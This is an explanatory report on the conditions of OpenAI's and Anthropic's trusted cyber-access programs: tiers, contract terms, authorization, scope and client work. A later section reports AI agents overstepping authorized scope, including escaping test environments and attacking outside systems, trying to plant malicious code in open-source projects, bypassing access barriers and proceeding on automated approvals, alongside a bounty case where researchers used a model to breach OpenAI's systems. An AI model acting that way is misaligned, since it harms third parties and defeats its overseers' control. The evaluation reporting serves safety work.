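# Conditions of trusted AI access for security work: permitted use, logging, reporting and revocation

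## The programs and the documents that bind participants

In a trusted access program, an AI developer relaxes its security-related blocks for verified users who accept extra terms. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both started one in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak, though its legal text still has the older name, Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). Both companies admit organizations and individual researchers, who become participants once approved.

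The programs exist because both companies safeguard their models with trained refusals and separate filters that stop or limit requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants and participants, says nobody needs special approval for ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code, patching known issues or triaging security alerts.

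### Why a defender's request looks like an attacker's

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner never intended, such as take control of the machine. Defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a patch fixes it, but attackers can use the same code to break in. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes using one of the company's security models on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective layers. OpenAI's researchers reported the flaws to Google through coordinated disclosure, which means privately reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing it. A criminal with the same output would have had a head start on attacking Chrome users.

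Work that serves both defenders and attackers is dual-use, and the wording of a request seldom shows which of them is asking. Suppose a regional bank hires a firm of penetration testers, who attack clients' systems and report the weaknesses they find. One tester notices that the bank's remote-login server has a known flaw and asks a model for a working exploit. A thief who has scanned the same server from outside could type the same sentence. Unlike the thief, the tester has the bank's authorization, which is its permission to test, and a scope, which is the set of systems, methods and dates that the permission covers. Neither is visible in the prompt, and a thief can claim to have both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the milder example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come before a patch or before a break-in.

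A filter that checks only the request must therefore turn away some honest testers or help some thieves. Trusted access bases part of the decision on who is asking. The developer checks identity and professional purpose, then loosens the filters for that account or offers a model trained to refuse less. In return, the participant promises to do only authorized work, keep the access among its own people and accept monitoring. These promises give the developer a known party to cut off or pursue afterwards, but they do not stop a bad request as a filter does. OpenAI writes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

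### From a pilot to tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February 2026, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. By April it planned to extend the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

Anthropic started two programs that April. On the 7th it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple among them. The project began with about 50 partners. In June the company extended it to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says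 that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The CVP was the more modest of the two programs and had one level of access. Anthropic launched it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker at security work than Mythos Preview, and was testing automatic blocks on Opus 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Security professionals whose legitimate work was blocked could request a "safeguards adjustment" through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form.

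A dispute over US government restrictions on two newer Claude models lasted several weeks that summer and ended when the government lifted the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. On 10 August OpenAI split its program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier. Anthropic replaced its single level with three on 6 October and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. Most recently, on 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a limited number of Red customers, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

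### What the current tiers permit

The table follows the two companies' current help pages. In the table, "red teaming" means imitating a real attacker against an organization that has agreed to it.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work the tier is for | Limits on models or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organizations, governments | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, patch validation | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol; normally standard safeguards on newer ones |
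| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6 Cyber included; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| CVP Defense Access | Individuals, organizations | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage and validation | No default cap on users |
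| CVP Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit and offensive tool development | Up to 75 users |
| CVP Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques | Up to 25 users |

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies the safeguards. OpenAI's tiers determine both the safeguards and which models a participant gets, and the benefits of an approval can change as OpenAI releases new models. Blue participants get fewer refusals than the general public on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, they get fewer refusals only if their organization also holds Red approval.

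The gap between Blue and Red is wide for penetration testers. When OpenAI launched the tiers, it published an internal test made up of requests for advanced work, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0 percent of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.0 percent with Blue access and 1.5 percent without it. The test measures how often a model responds, not how good its responses are. Even so, Blue would have made almost no difference to the invented firm on such requests.

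### The layers of documents

Several documents set out a participant's obligations, and the most basic is the ordinary service contract that every business customer has. For OpenAI, this is the Services Agreement on its website or, if the customer has signed one, an Enterprise Agreement. For Anthropic, it is the Commercial Terms of Service or another agreement with the customer, according to Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

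Participants in both programs also remain bound by the company's usage policy, which lists what no customer may do. Anthropic states on its help page that its policy applies in full in every tier, and OpenAI makes compliance with its own policies a condition of access. A participant whose request breaches the policy is therefore in breach even if loosened safeguards let the model answer it. Both companies also warn that some safeguards may continue to block legitimate work after approval.

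The program addendum, a set of terms added to the service contract, sits above the policy. OpenAI's addendum has six clauses, plus three more for government users. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay-language application form, contains the whole text in English. The applicant's answers on the form become part of the addendum, as do the applicant's attestations, which are formal statements that a fact is true or a control is in place. The applicant warrants that the answers are correct and must tell OpenAI in writing when they no longer are. A false answer, or a failure to update one, is a material breach of both the addendum and the main contract. If the invented firm describes its work as testing banks and later takes on hospitals, it would be wise to check whether its answers are still correct.

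The addendum has no general rule for resolving conflicts with the Services Agreement, and the two conflict over third-party access. The Services Agreement lets customers build OpenAI's models into their own applications and offer those to end users, but the addendum bars participants from sharing the program's capabilities with third parties, or selling them, without OpenAI's prior written consent. The addendum's narrower rule presumably governs program access, since it would otherwise have no effect.

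OpenAI's addendum requires the participant to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties because of a use that violated the addendum. This applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the Services Agreement, and the limits on liability in that agreement do not apply. Suppose one of the firm's testers uses the model against the bank's payroll supplier, whose systems the bank had no right to offer for testing. If the supplier wins damages from OpenAI, the firm has to pay them, even if they exceed the liability cap in its main contract. Only government bodies that the law bars from accepting such a clause are exempt.

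Anthropic's counterpart is the set of program terms that applicants accept in its Verification Portal. These cover internal use, which means security work on the participant's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug hunting. Testing a client's systems is external use. The invented firm would first need a CVP tier, then a second approval for its testing service, which requires accepting the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Each further service it offers needs its own approval.

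The approval notice applies these general terms to a particular participant. A participant has posted one online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), dated 2 September and so issued under the older single-level program. Anthropic limits the approval to one organization's account and to the uses described in the application, and makes it subject to the Usage Policy. Much as at OpenAI, what the applicant wrote on the application form therefore limits what it may do. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow the access or revoke it entirely. OpenAI's addendum provides for suspension, which stops access temporarily.

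None of these documents authorizes an attack on anyone's system, so only the bank can give the firm the right to probe its systems. OpenAI states on its help page that Daybreak does not allow testing systems without the owner's explicit permission.

The help pages are the least formal of these documents and change the most quickly. In an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applications were closed for all customer-facing products built on the program's models; the current version opens them for some defensive products. OpenAI's August announcement offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals, but the current help page reserves Red for organizations, with some exceptions. Help pages can also differ from the contract. OpenAI's help page defines cyber abuse in one sentence, which includes exceeding the authorization a client gave. The addendum has a longer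 list of forbidden acts, with exceptions for benign research and authorized testing. The customer agrees to the addendum, so its wording is the safer guide to the contract, but a cautious participant would satisfy both.

Buying access through a cloud provider adds or replaces a set of terms. Customers who use Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, work under a separate version of OpenAI's Services Agreement that Amazon hosts. CVP participants on Google Cloud's Agent Platform must accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum for each project and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. This setting is used for data retention, which means storing prompts and outputs for a set period. Anthropic requires retention in the CVP, except for some organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which nobody stores prompts and outputs after the model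 has processed a request. Retention is also the default for Covered Models, which Anthropic has designated as capable enough to need retention and safety review.

### Which texts are public

An outsider can read nearly everything that binds a Daybreak participant: the Services Agreement, the usage policies, the addendum and the help pages. An outsider can't read contracts that OpenAI negotiated with a particular customer, the participant's answers or the approval it received. The English application form now uses the name Daybreak, but the addendum on the Malay form still uses Trusted Access for Cyber, so an applicant should keep a copy of the text it accepted.

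Anthropic publishes less. Its Usage Policy and help pages are public, but the CVP terms and the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum do not appear to be. Outsiders have to infer the terms from the help pages, where Anthropic says, for instance, that serving customers without approval violates the terms and is grounds for removal. Only the parties can check whether the terms take precedence over a negotiated contract.

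Glasswing's agreements are even more obscure. In a statement Babu quoted for Reuters in May, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that there had ever been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. The agreements partners signed did contain confidentiality protections, at the partners' request. By then Anthropic had begun telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings at their own discretion. The agreements still matter after the October merger because Anthropic lets former Glasswing and CVP members keep using their existing models under their existing terms. Two organizations in the same CVP tier may therefore have different contracts.

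Participants can download their application and the program terms as a PDF from the Verification Portal. A client such as the regional bank could ask its testing firm for that file and the approval notice before letting the firm use a Claude model on its systems.

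## Deciding whether a target and a use are permitted

Before a tester at the invented firm sends a request to a model, the firm needs answers to four questions, best taken in this order:

1. Does the firm own or operate the target, or have authorization to test it?
2. Does the activity fall within the use that the developer approved?
3. Does the firm's tier cover that kind of work?
4. Does the developer prohibit the activity in every tier?

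All four questions follow from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, though neither company publishes the test in this form. Authorization comes first because no approval or tier can replace it.

The model's response does not reliably show whether a target and a use are permitted. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block is not in itself a sign of a violation.

### Who can authorize a test

OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems, applications, accounts, networks and data that the participant owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test or analyze. Anthropic bans compromising computer systems without authorization, but exempts security research, testing and tool development when the user owns or operates the system, has the system owner's authorization, or is working within the scope of a bug bounty program or a vulnerability disclosure policy. In every case the activity must also comply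 with the law. In a bug bounty program, an owner invites outsiders to look for flaws in named systems and pays for what they find. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an owner's published statement of how to report flaws and, often, what testing the owner will tolerate.

Neither company's public terms specify a form for the authorization. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Its listed requirements for testing firms don't include that confirmation, but its Usage Policy still requires them to have the owner's permission. The firm's best evidence would be a letter from the bank naming the systems, methods and dates.

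Authorization is harder to establish for rented systems. Suppose the bank runs its website on a hosting company's machines. The firm neither owns nor operates the website, so under Anthropic's policy it needs authorization from "the system owner", which could mean the bank, the hosting company or both. OpenAI requires explicit authorization without specifying who must give it. A careful firm would check that the hosting company's rules allow customers to commission such tests.

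### OpenAI's approved uses and its two definitions of cyber abuse

In its addendum, OpenAI grants access only for "Approved Use Cases", which it defines as legitimate, defensive and authorized security purposes. These include real-world security testing, vulnerability research and defensive readiness, and exclude uses that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". Almost any penetration test could crash a server, so a literal reading of "may" would rule out much of the work that Daybreak Red exists for. OpenAI presumably means tests that are likely to do damage the owner has not accepted, but it has not published a threshold.

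An approved use must also comply with OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, on which the addendum and the help page differ. The addendum lists prohibited acts: unauthorized access, exploitation, credential theft, data exfiltration (copying data out of a system), malware or destructive capabilities, social engineering, evasion, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others), denial-of-service activity, and help to sanctioned entities or known malicious actors. Penetration testers routinely do several of these things, so their firms depend on the exception that follows the list. It permits benign defensive, educational and research uses, as well as authorized security testing, provided the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorization or give actionable help to abusers.

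On the help page, OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Dual-use work counts as abuse if the person doing it has malicious intent, lacks permission or acts "in excess of granted authorization". The definition lists no techniques or exceptions.

The two definitions usually give the same answer. Suppose the bank lets a tester break into a server but forbids copying customer records, and the tester copies them anyway. This is abuse under the help page because the tester exceeded the authorization. Under the addendum it is data exfiltration, and the exception for authorized testing probably does not apply, since the bank did not authorize the copying.

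The addendum and the help page sometimes give different answers. If a bank under sanctions hired the firm and signed a valid authorization, the work could still be abuse under the addendum, as assistance to a sanctioned entity, but the help page has no equivalent rule. A tester who has full authorization but secretly plans to sell the findings clearly commits abuse under the help page, because malicious intent is enough. Under the addendum, OpenAI would have to argue that the test was not "benign" or that it enabled real-world harm.

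### Anthropic's policy and its list for every tier

Anthropic's ban on compromising systems covers discovering vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them. It also covers gaining unauthorized access, bypassing security controls, creating malware, and conducting denial-of-service attacks or building tools for them. Some of these entries, such as those on malware and denial of service, omit the words "without authorization" that others include. The omission should not affect authorized testing, because the exemption for such testing applies to the whole section.

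The exemption does not cover the rest of Anthropic's policy. In a separate section on fraud, Anthropic prohibits generating content for social engineering or phishing, including websites that imitate real ones. Testing firms often send fake phishing messages to a client's staff, with the client's consent, to see who clicks. Anthropic could reasonably decide that an exercise with the client's consent is not fraud, but the section makes no exception for one. The firm should describe such exercises in its application and check that the approval covers them.

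Anthropic prohibits unauthorized access to critical systems, such as financial ones, and facilitating the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A bank's consent therefore matters for access to its own systems. Consent would be a weaker defense for a test that took a power station offline, because the rule on disruption has no exception for authorized work.

The CVP adds a further list. Anthropic prohibits the following in every tier, Specialized Access included:

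- destroying data or devices on a large scale
- denial-of-service attacks
- causing damage in the physical world
- extortion
- interfering with elections
- any request that states a malicious aim

The list has no exception for a consenting owner. It also leaves some doubt about imitation, which is central to red teaming. A tester in the Red Team tier may emulate an adversary, but a prompt written as a thief planning to rob the bank contains stated malicious intent. Describing the exercise truthfully ("an authorized test that imitates a known criminal group") avoids the problem. A simulated ransomware attack, in which testers encrypt dummy files and leave a mock ransom note, is harder to classify. Real ransomware involves extortion and often mass destruction of data, and Anthropic has not published a rule for simulations.

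### Narrower terms for government users

The OpenAI addendum adds three clauses for government users of Daybreak. Their work must be lawful, authorized and defensive. It must support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. It must not involve offensive operations, unauthorized access, deploying or improving malware, credential theft, phishing, data exfiltration, sabotage or denial-of-service activity.

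This list has no exception for authorized testing. The addendum's general exception might still apply, because the government clauses supplement the ordinary ones, but a specific prohibition would normally override a general permission. An agency that wants its red team to send test phishing messages to its own staff would need a written answer from OpenAI.

Government access also excludes general corporate security, commercial product development, resale and any other work outside the approved scope. Contractors may use it only within that scope. If the invented firm used government access to test a ministry's network, it would still need its ordinary Daybreak approval to test the bank.

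Anthropic has no separate CVP tier for governments, and government red teams apply for Red Team Access like other applicants. The Usage Policy lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions by contract to the public mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate, so the public text does not reliably show what a particular agency may do.

### Six requests at the testing firm

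Suppose the invented firm has Daybreak Red and CVP Red Team Access, any separate permission the two companies require for client work, and a signed letter from the regional bank. The table gives the likely answers to six requests.

| Request | Under Daybreak Red | Under CVP Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the bank's staging server | Yes | Yes |
| Attack the bank's live payment system | Yes if the letter names it, but the limit on disruption is unclear | Probably for the bank's own software; links to interbank systems may need Specialized Access |
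| Probe a supplier's server found during the test | No, unless the supplier agrees | No, unless the supplier agrees |
| Study an open-source library offline | Yes | Yes |
| Test a public bug bounty target | Probably, within the bounty's rules | Yes, within the bounty's rules |
| Run a denial-of-service test the bank has approved | Unclear | No |

**The staging server.** A staging server is a copy of a system on which developers try out changes before release. The bank's letter lists it, and an authorized penetration test is the central use of both tiers. With only Daybreak Blue or CVP Defense Access, the firm would still have the bank's authorization but would be on the wrong tier for the test. The remaining risk is that staging systems sometimes contain real customer data or send messages to real outside services, and the bank's permission to attack the server does not automatically cover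 either.

The letter must name the live payment system, because permission to attack the copy does not cover it. OpenAI's addendum excludes live targets only when authorization is missing, so handling real payments does not by itself rule the system out. It is less clear whether the test would fall under the exclusion of uses that may cause disruption. The firm could reduce that doubt by agreeing on a quiet period, a list of forbidden actions and a contact who can stop the test.

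With Anthropic, the difficulty is deciding which access tier a target requires. Anthropic gives interbank transfer infrastructure as an example of what Specialized Access is for. A regional bank's payment website probably does not qualify, but the bank's connection to a national clearing network might. Anthropic does not define the boundary. It asks Specialized applicants to show what they cannot accomplish with Red Team Access, so the firm might start with the website under Red Team Access and ask Anthropic about the connection. Because the bank does not own the clearing network, the firm would also need the network owner's permission.

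Suppose a tester exploring a bank's network finds a working link to a server run by the company that prints the bank's statements. The bank cannot authorize an attack on that server. Anthropic's policy requires the owner's permission even to look for vulnerabilities there, and under OpenAI's help page the tester would be exceeding the authorization granted. The tester should stop at the link, record it and tell the bank, which can ask the supplier for permission.

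The rules are less clear about how much the tester may learn about the server without touching it. A configuration file on the bank's own machine is within scope, and a model may presumably explain the file even if it mentions the supplier. But OpenAI's rule covers analyzing a system as well as testing it, and neither company explains when reading about a neighboring system becomes analysis of it. If the supplier has a bug bounty that includes the server, that could provide the missing authorization. The firm would then have to follow the bounty's rules, which may conflict with the firm's duty to report everything to the bank.

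The bank's software uses an open-source library that volunteers maintain. A tester downloads it, runs it on the firm's own isolated computer and asks a model to look for flaws. The request fits Anthropic's exemption for systems the user owns or operates because no one else's system is involved, even though volunteers wrote the code. It also counts as vulnerability research, a use OpenAI approves.

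A participant in a lower tier could do part of this work. OpenAI recommends Blue for vulnerability discovery and Red for exploit validation. Anthropic likewise puts vulnerability validation in Defense Access and exploit development in Red Team Access. But proving that a flaw is real often requires a small exploit, and Anthropic does not specify how far validation may go before it becomes exploit development. Running the finished exploit against a stranger's website that uses the library would be a new request and would not be permitted.

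**The bug bounty target.** Suppose a software company invites anyone to test its public website. Anthropic's Usage Policy expressly exempts work within an authorized bounty's scope. The CVP covers such work in every tier if the participant does it independently, within the bounty's rules, and not for a client. OpenAI does not mention bounties in the addendum or on the Daybreak help page, but it probably permits this work too, because a published invitation to test named systems looks like explicit authorization and the addendum's exception includes responsible disclosure.

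The bounty's rules then set the scope. If they ban automated scanning, using a model to scan the site exceeds the authorization under either company's terms. The firm should also compare the work with what it wrote in its access applications. If it told both developers that it tests clients' systems under contract, bounty hunting is a new use, and the firm may need to update its answers to OpenAI.

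**The denial-of-service test.** A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic. The bank wants to know whether its website would survive one and has approved a test in writing. The CVP's list still prohibits the test in every tier. Read alone, the exemption in Anthropic's Usage Policy would seem to allow it because the owner has agreed, but a participant must comply with both the policy and the list.

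OpenAI's position is hard to determine. The addendum lists denial-of-service activity as abuse, yet the exception permits authorized security testing. The help page's definition emphasizes missing authorization, which would favor the test, but the approved uses exclude anything that may cause disruption, and this test is designed to cause it. The firm could ask OpenAI for a written answer or run the test with conventional tools and no model. Neither company specifies whether its rule covers milder work, such as a load test that stays below the point of failure or the study of a flaw that crashes a single server.

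### The Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI case

A 2026 bug bounty case showed how far an authorized test can go beyond its starting point. In September, Hacktron AI, a three-person security startup, disclosed that it had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal systems in July. The fullest account is a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026). On 25 July the researchers found a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum. They tried and failed to write an exploit with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offered to qualified security researchers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a method that worked.

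The researchers entered the server that hosted the forum and obtained login tokens, which keep users signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on other OpenAI services. Through one employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers reached OpenAI's main internal code repository, read some files and proposed a code change to prove that they could. The repository did not contain the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers reported that they stopped once they realized they could reach sensitive data. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the breach took less than 72 hours.

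OpenAI confirmed two problems, one in Discourse and one in the configuration of its own login system. It thanked Hacktron and paid it $6,500 through the bounty program, so 凤凰网 describes the work as an authorized security test. The payment is good evidence that OpenAI accepted the work afterwards, but it does not show that every step was in scope beforehand. It is not public whether the bounty's rules at the time covered a server running another company's software, or using employees' tokens to gain further access. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), Hacktron had already entered the code repository when it reported the vulnerabilities. Many owners would want a report after the first successful break-in, and a firm in the same position would be safer asking before it used an employee's account.

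Whether Hacktron had program approval is also only partly established. The special version of Opus 4.8 strongly suggests that Hacktron had gone through some form of verification, presumably the CVP. Anthropic later listed Opus 5 among the models the single-level CVP had covered, but it is not public whether that coverage began on the night of release or included Hacktron's account. Anthropic declined to comment.

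If Hacktron had access to Opus 5 with loosened safeguards, the program worked as Anthropic designed it to, by helping verified researchers find and report a serious weakness. If Hacktron used the ordinary version, the standard safeguards did not stop the model from developing a working exploit for a live system, and a criminal might have obtained the same help.

### When an agent leaves the scope

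Hacktron's researchers chose each step themselves. Testers increasingly let an AI agent choose the steps instead. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own by running programs and reading the results. It can act outside the scope without anyone at the firm deciding that it should.

The participant is still accountable for what its agent does. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the Usage Policy, including when the agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems. The OpenAI addendum makes the customer responsible for all activity under its approved credentials. Neither rule has an exception for an agent that ignored its instructions. If the firm's agent followed the link to the statement printer's server and broke in, both developers would treat the break-in as the firm's own act, and the firm would face any penalties.

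Johnson reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped internal test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a major online repository of AI code. Two further cases that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August are closer to a testing firm's situation, because in both an outside organization was running a security exercise with a defined target.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the first exercise. It told agents which simulated networks to attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. It also gave them live internet access for downloading tools, but did not explain which uses were allowed. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended boundary. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included registering accounts with outside services. The rest involved another developer's models.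 AISI identified the missing instruction as a possible cause.

Irregular, a security testing company, ran the second exercise. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model attacked the real site and used login details it found there. The model was following its instructions as written. A firm that identifies a target only by name and relies on a network barrier it has not checked could cause the same accident.

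AISI has since measured how much an explicit instruction helps. Its results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that Daybreak Red participants can use with fewer refusals. AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the scope did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. Its actions included trying to get malicious code into open-source projects that were not part of the challenge. When AISI edited the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent.

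One clear sentence thus removed nearly all of the violations, though a firm that runs hundreds of agent sessions could still expect an occasional violation. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope in its written reasoning every time yet often went beyond it, so ignorance of the scope does not explain the failures. AISI also found that Astra often asked the user's permission for certain actions (81 percent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27 percent), in some cases even though it had recognized that the replies were automated. OpenAI does not specify which runs these percentages are based on.

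The numbers are limited evidence because the test was simulated. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outside targets only when it rightly concludes that they are simulated, the test shows much less about how it would behave in a bank's network. AISI is running further experiments on this. There is also reason not to dismiss the results, because in earlier real incidents, models from other developers went out of scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated.

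OpenAI's own tests gave more favorable results. In one, OpenAI placed a tempting but off-limits service next to very difficult hacking challenges and removed the usual security safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits service in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. The test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI cautions that this result does not mean Astra would respect every boundary. In another test, agents doing office work met a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. These were mostly low-stakes situations, but they suggest that a technical barrier is a weaker signal to an agent than an explicit instruction not to attempt access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope,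 and these tests support that.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, the model it announced in November for selected Red customers, specifically to stay within scope, partly through a simulation modeled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that customers were worried about causing something similar while testing their own companies. He said the aim was a model that is good at following instructions about "what you should touch and what you should not touch". According to Johnson, OpenAI cites internal tests that show better adherence to limits on out-of-scope work. Because GPT-6 Cyber was trained on a version of the incident and Astra was not, a good score on a similar test would be weaker evidence about unfamiliar networks than Astra's score was.

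Based on these findings, the invented firm's instructions to its agent should identify the bank's systems by network address as well as by name, and state whether the agent may use the internet and for what. They should tell the agent to treat every other system as real and off limits, and to wait for a named person's answer when it needs permission. A separate network control should block everything outside the listed addresses, because even the explicit instruction in AISI's test failed twice.

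If an agent gets out anyway, the firm has to stop it and tell the bank. The addendum also requires the firm to notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used the access for anything other than an approved use. The clause does not mention agents, but an attack on the statement printer's server would not be an approved use, whether a person or an agent started it.

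## Controlling who uses the access

Anthropic and OpenAI both initially approve participants for internal use only. That approval does not let the invented firm use a model with loosened safeguards to attack the regional bank's server, even with a signed letter from the bank permitting the attack. Anthropic counts a participant's own security work and independent bug hunting as internal use. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits Daybreak to the work of a participant's own authorized team and excludes customer-facing traffic, "externally offered security services" and product features that pass other people's requests to the model.

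These rules have little effect on a software company that tests its own products. The invented firm makes its money from testing other people's systems, so the default would cover little more than tests of its own office network.

Neither company explains the restriction at length, but it fits how the programs work. The developer checks the participant's identity and purpose but has not checked its customers. If the participant let customers send prompts, a criminal could get the loosened model by becoming a customer. Anthropic appears to have had a similar concern when it widened access to its Mythos 5 model. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, Anthropic limited direct interaction with the model to reduce misuse, and users reach it through partners' security tools.

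OpenAI's documents leave it unclear whether client work is allowed. The overview lets participants test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, and the addendum requires only that the participant's "own personnel" do the work. The firm's testers would meet both conditions at the bank. However, the onboarding guide expressly rules out security services sold to others. The guide is less formal than the addendum, but a firm that ignored it would be relying on a reading that OpenAI has told customers is wrong.

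The bank cannot obtain access and lend it to the firm. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. OpenAI does not define "personnel", so it is unclear whether a contractor's staff could qualify, and the bank would need a written answer before sharing access with them.

### What Anthropic allows for clients

Anthropic sorts uses of the CVP into internal use and three kinds of external use.

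| Category | What it covers | What the client may see | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The participant's own security work | No client is involved | Any CVP tier |
| Managed service | Staff use Claude to do security work for a customer | Finished work that staff have reviewed, but no raw model output | A tier, then approval for each service |
| Constrained product | Customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model | The tool's results, but no raw model output | A tier, then approval for each product; Defense Access only, with data retention on |
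| Unconstrained product | Any other customer-facing product, such as one that accepts customers' prompts | Not specified | Not yet available |

The firm's penetration tests are a managed service, and it needs Red Team Access before it can register them. Anthropic asks testing firms applying for this access to show one of the following in their own name: a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, or authority to assign CVE numbers. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted sample of recent client work. Neither route guarantees approval.

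An owner or administrator then registers the service. The application describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. This is in addition to its two-week target for Red Team Access, which it is currently missing because of high demand. The firm cannot edit or withdraw the application after submitting it, so a careless description of what the bank receives could cause problems.

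Anthropic does not define "raw output". A report that a tester has checked and written up is clearly a finished deliverable, while a full transcript of the agent's session, attached as evidence, is clearly raw. A working exploit that Claude wrote and a tester verified is harder to classify, because the tester has reviewed it but the code may be word for word what the model produced. The bank may want the exploit to confirm that its patch works. If the firm intends to hand over any exploit code, it should say so in its application.

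The firm would break the managed-service conditions if it let the bank's staff type questions during a test, even with a tester sitting beside them. A client portal with a chatbot that explains findings would be an unconstrained product if it used CVP access. The firm could build the chatbot on a Claude model with ordinary safeguards, in a separate workspace, which is a division of an organization's account with its own members and settings. Anthropic allows this in the Claude Console, its site for API customers. On a Team plan, CVP access covers the whole organization, so the firm could not separate the chatbot from that access.

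### OpenAI's ban and its partner program

For work outside its internal-only rule, OpenAI refers participants to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners can use Blue or Red in security products, managed services and client engagements, including penetration tests. The partners include large consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, and specialist security firms such as NCC Group and SpecterOps.

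OpenAI offers partners two routes, which resemble Anthropic's managed services and constrained products. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the results. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a limited workflow and customers see "curated outputs". Anthropic restricts such products to Defense Access, but OpenAI has not announced that it restricts them to Blue.

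A firm applies through an interest form. If OpenAI sees a good fit, it opens discussions, and its engineers help the partner build and test the service, including its safeguards. OpenAI does not promise admission, model access or a timetable.
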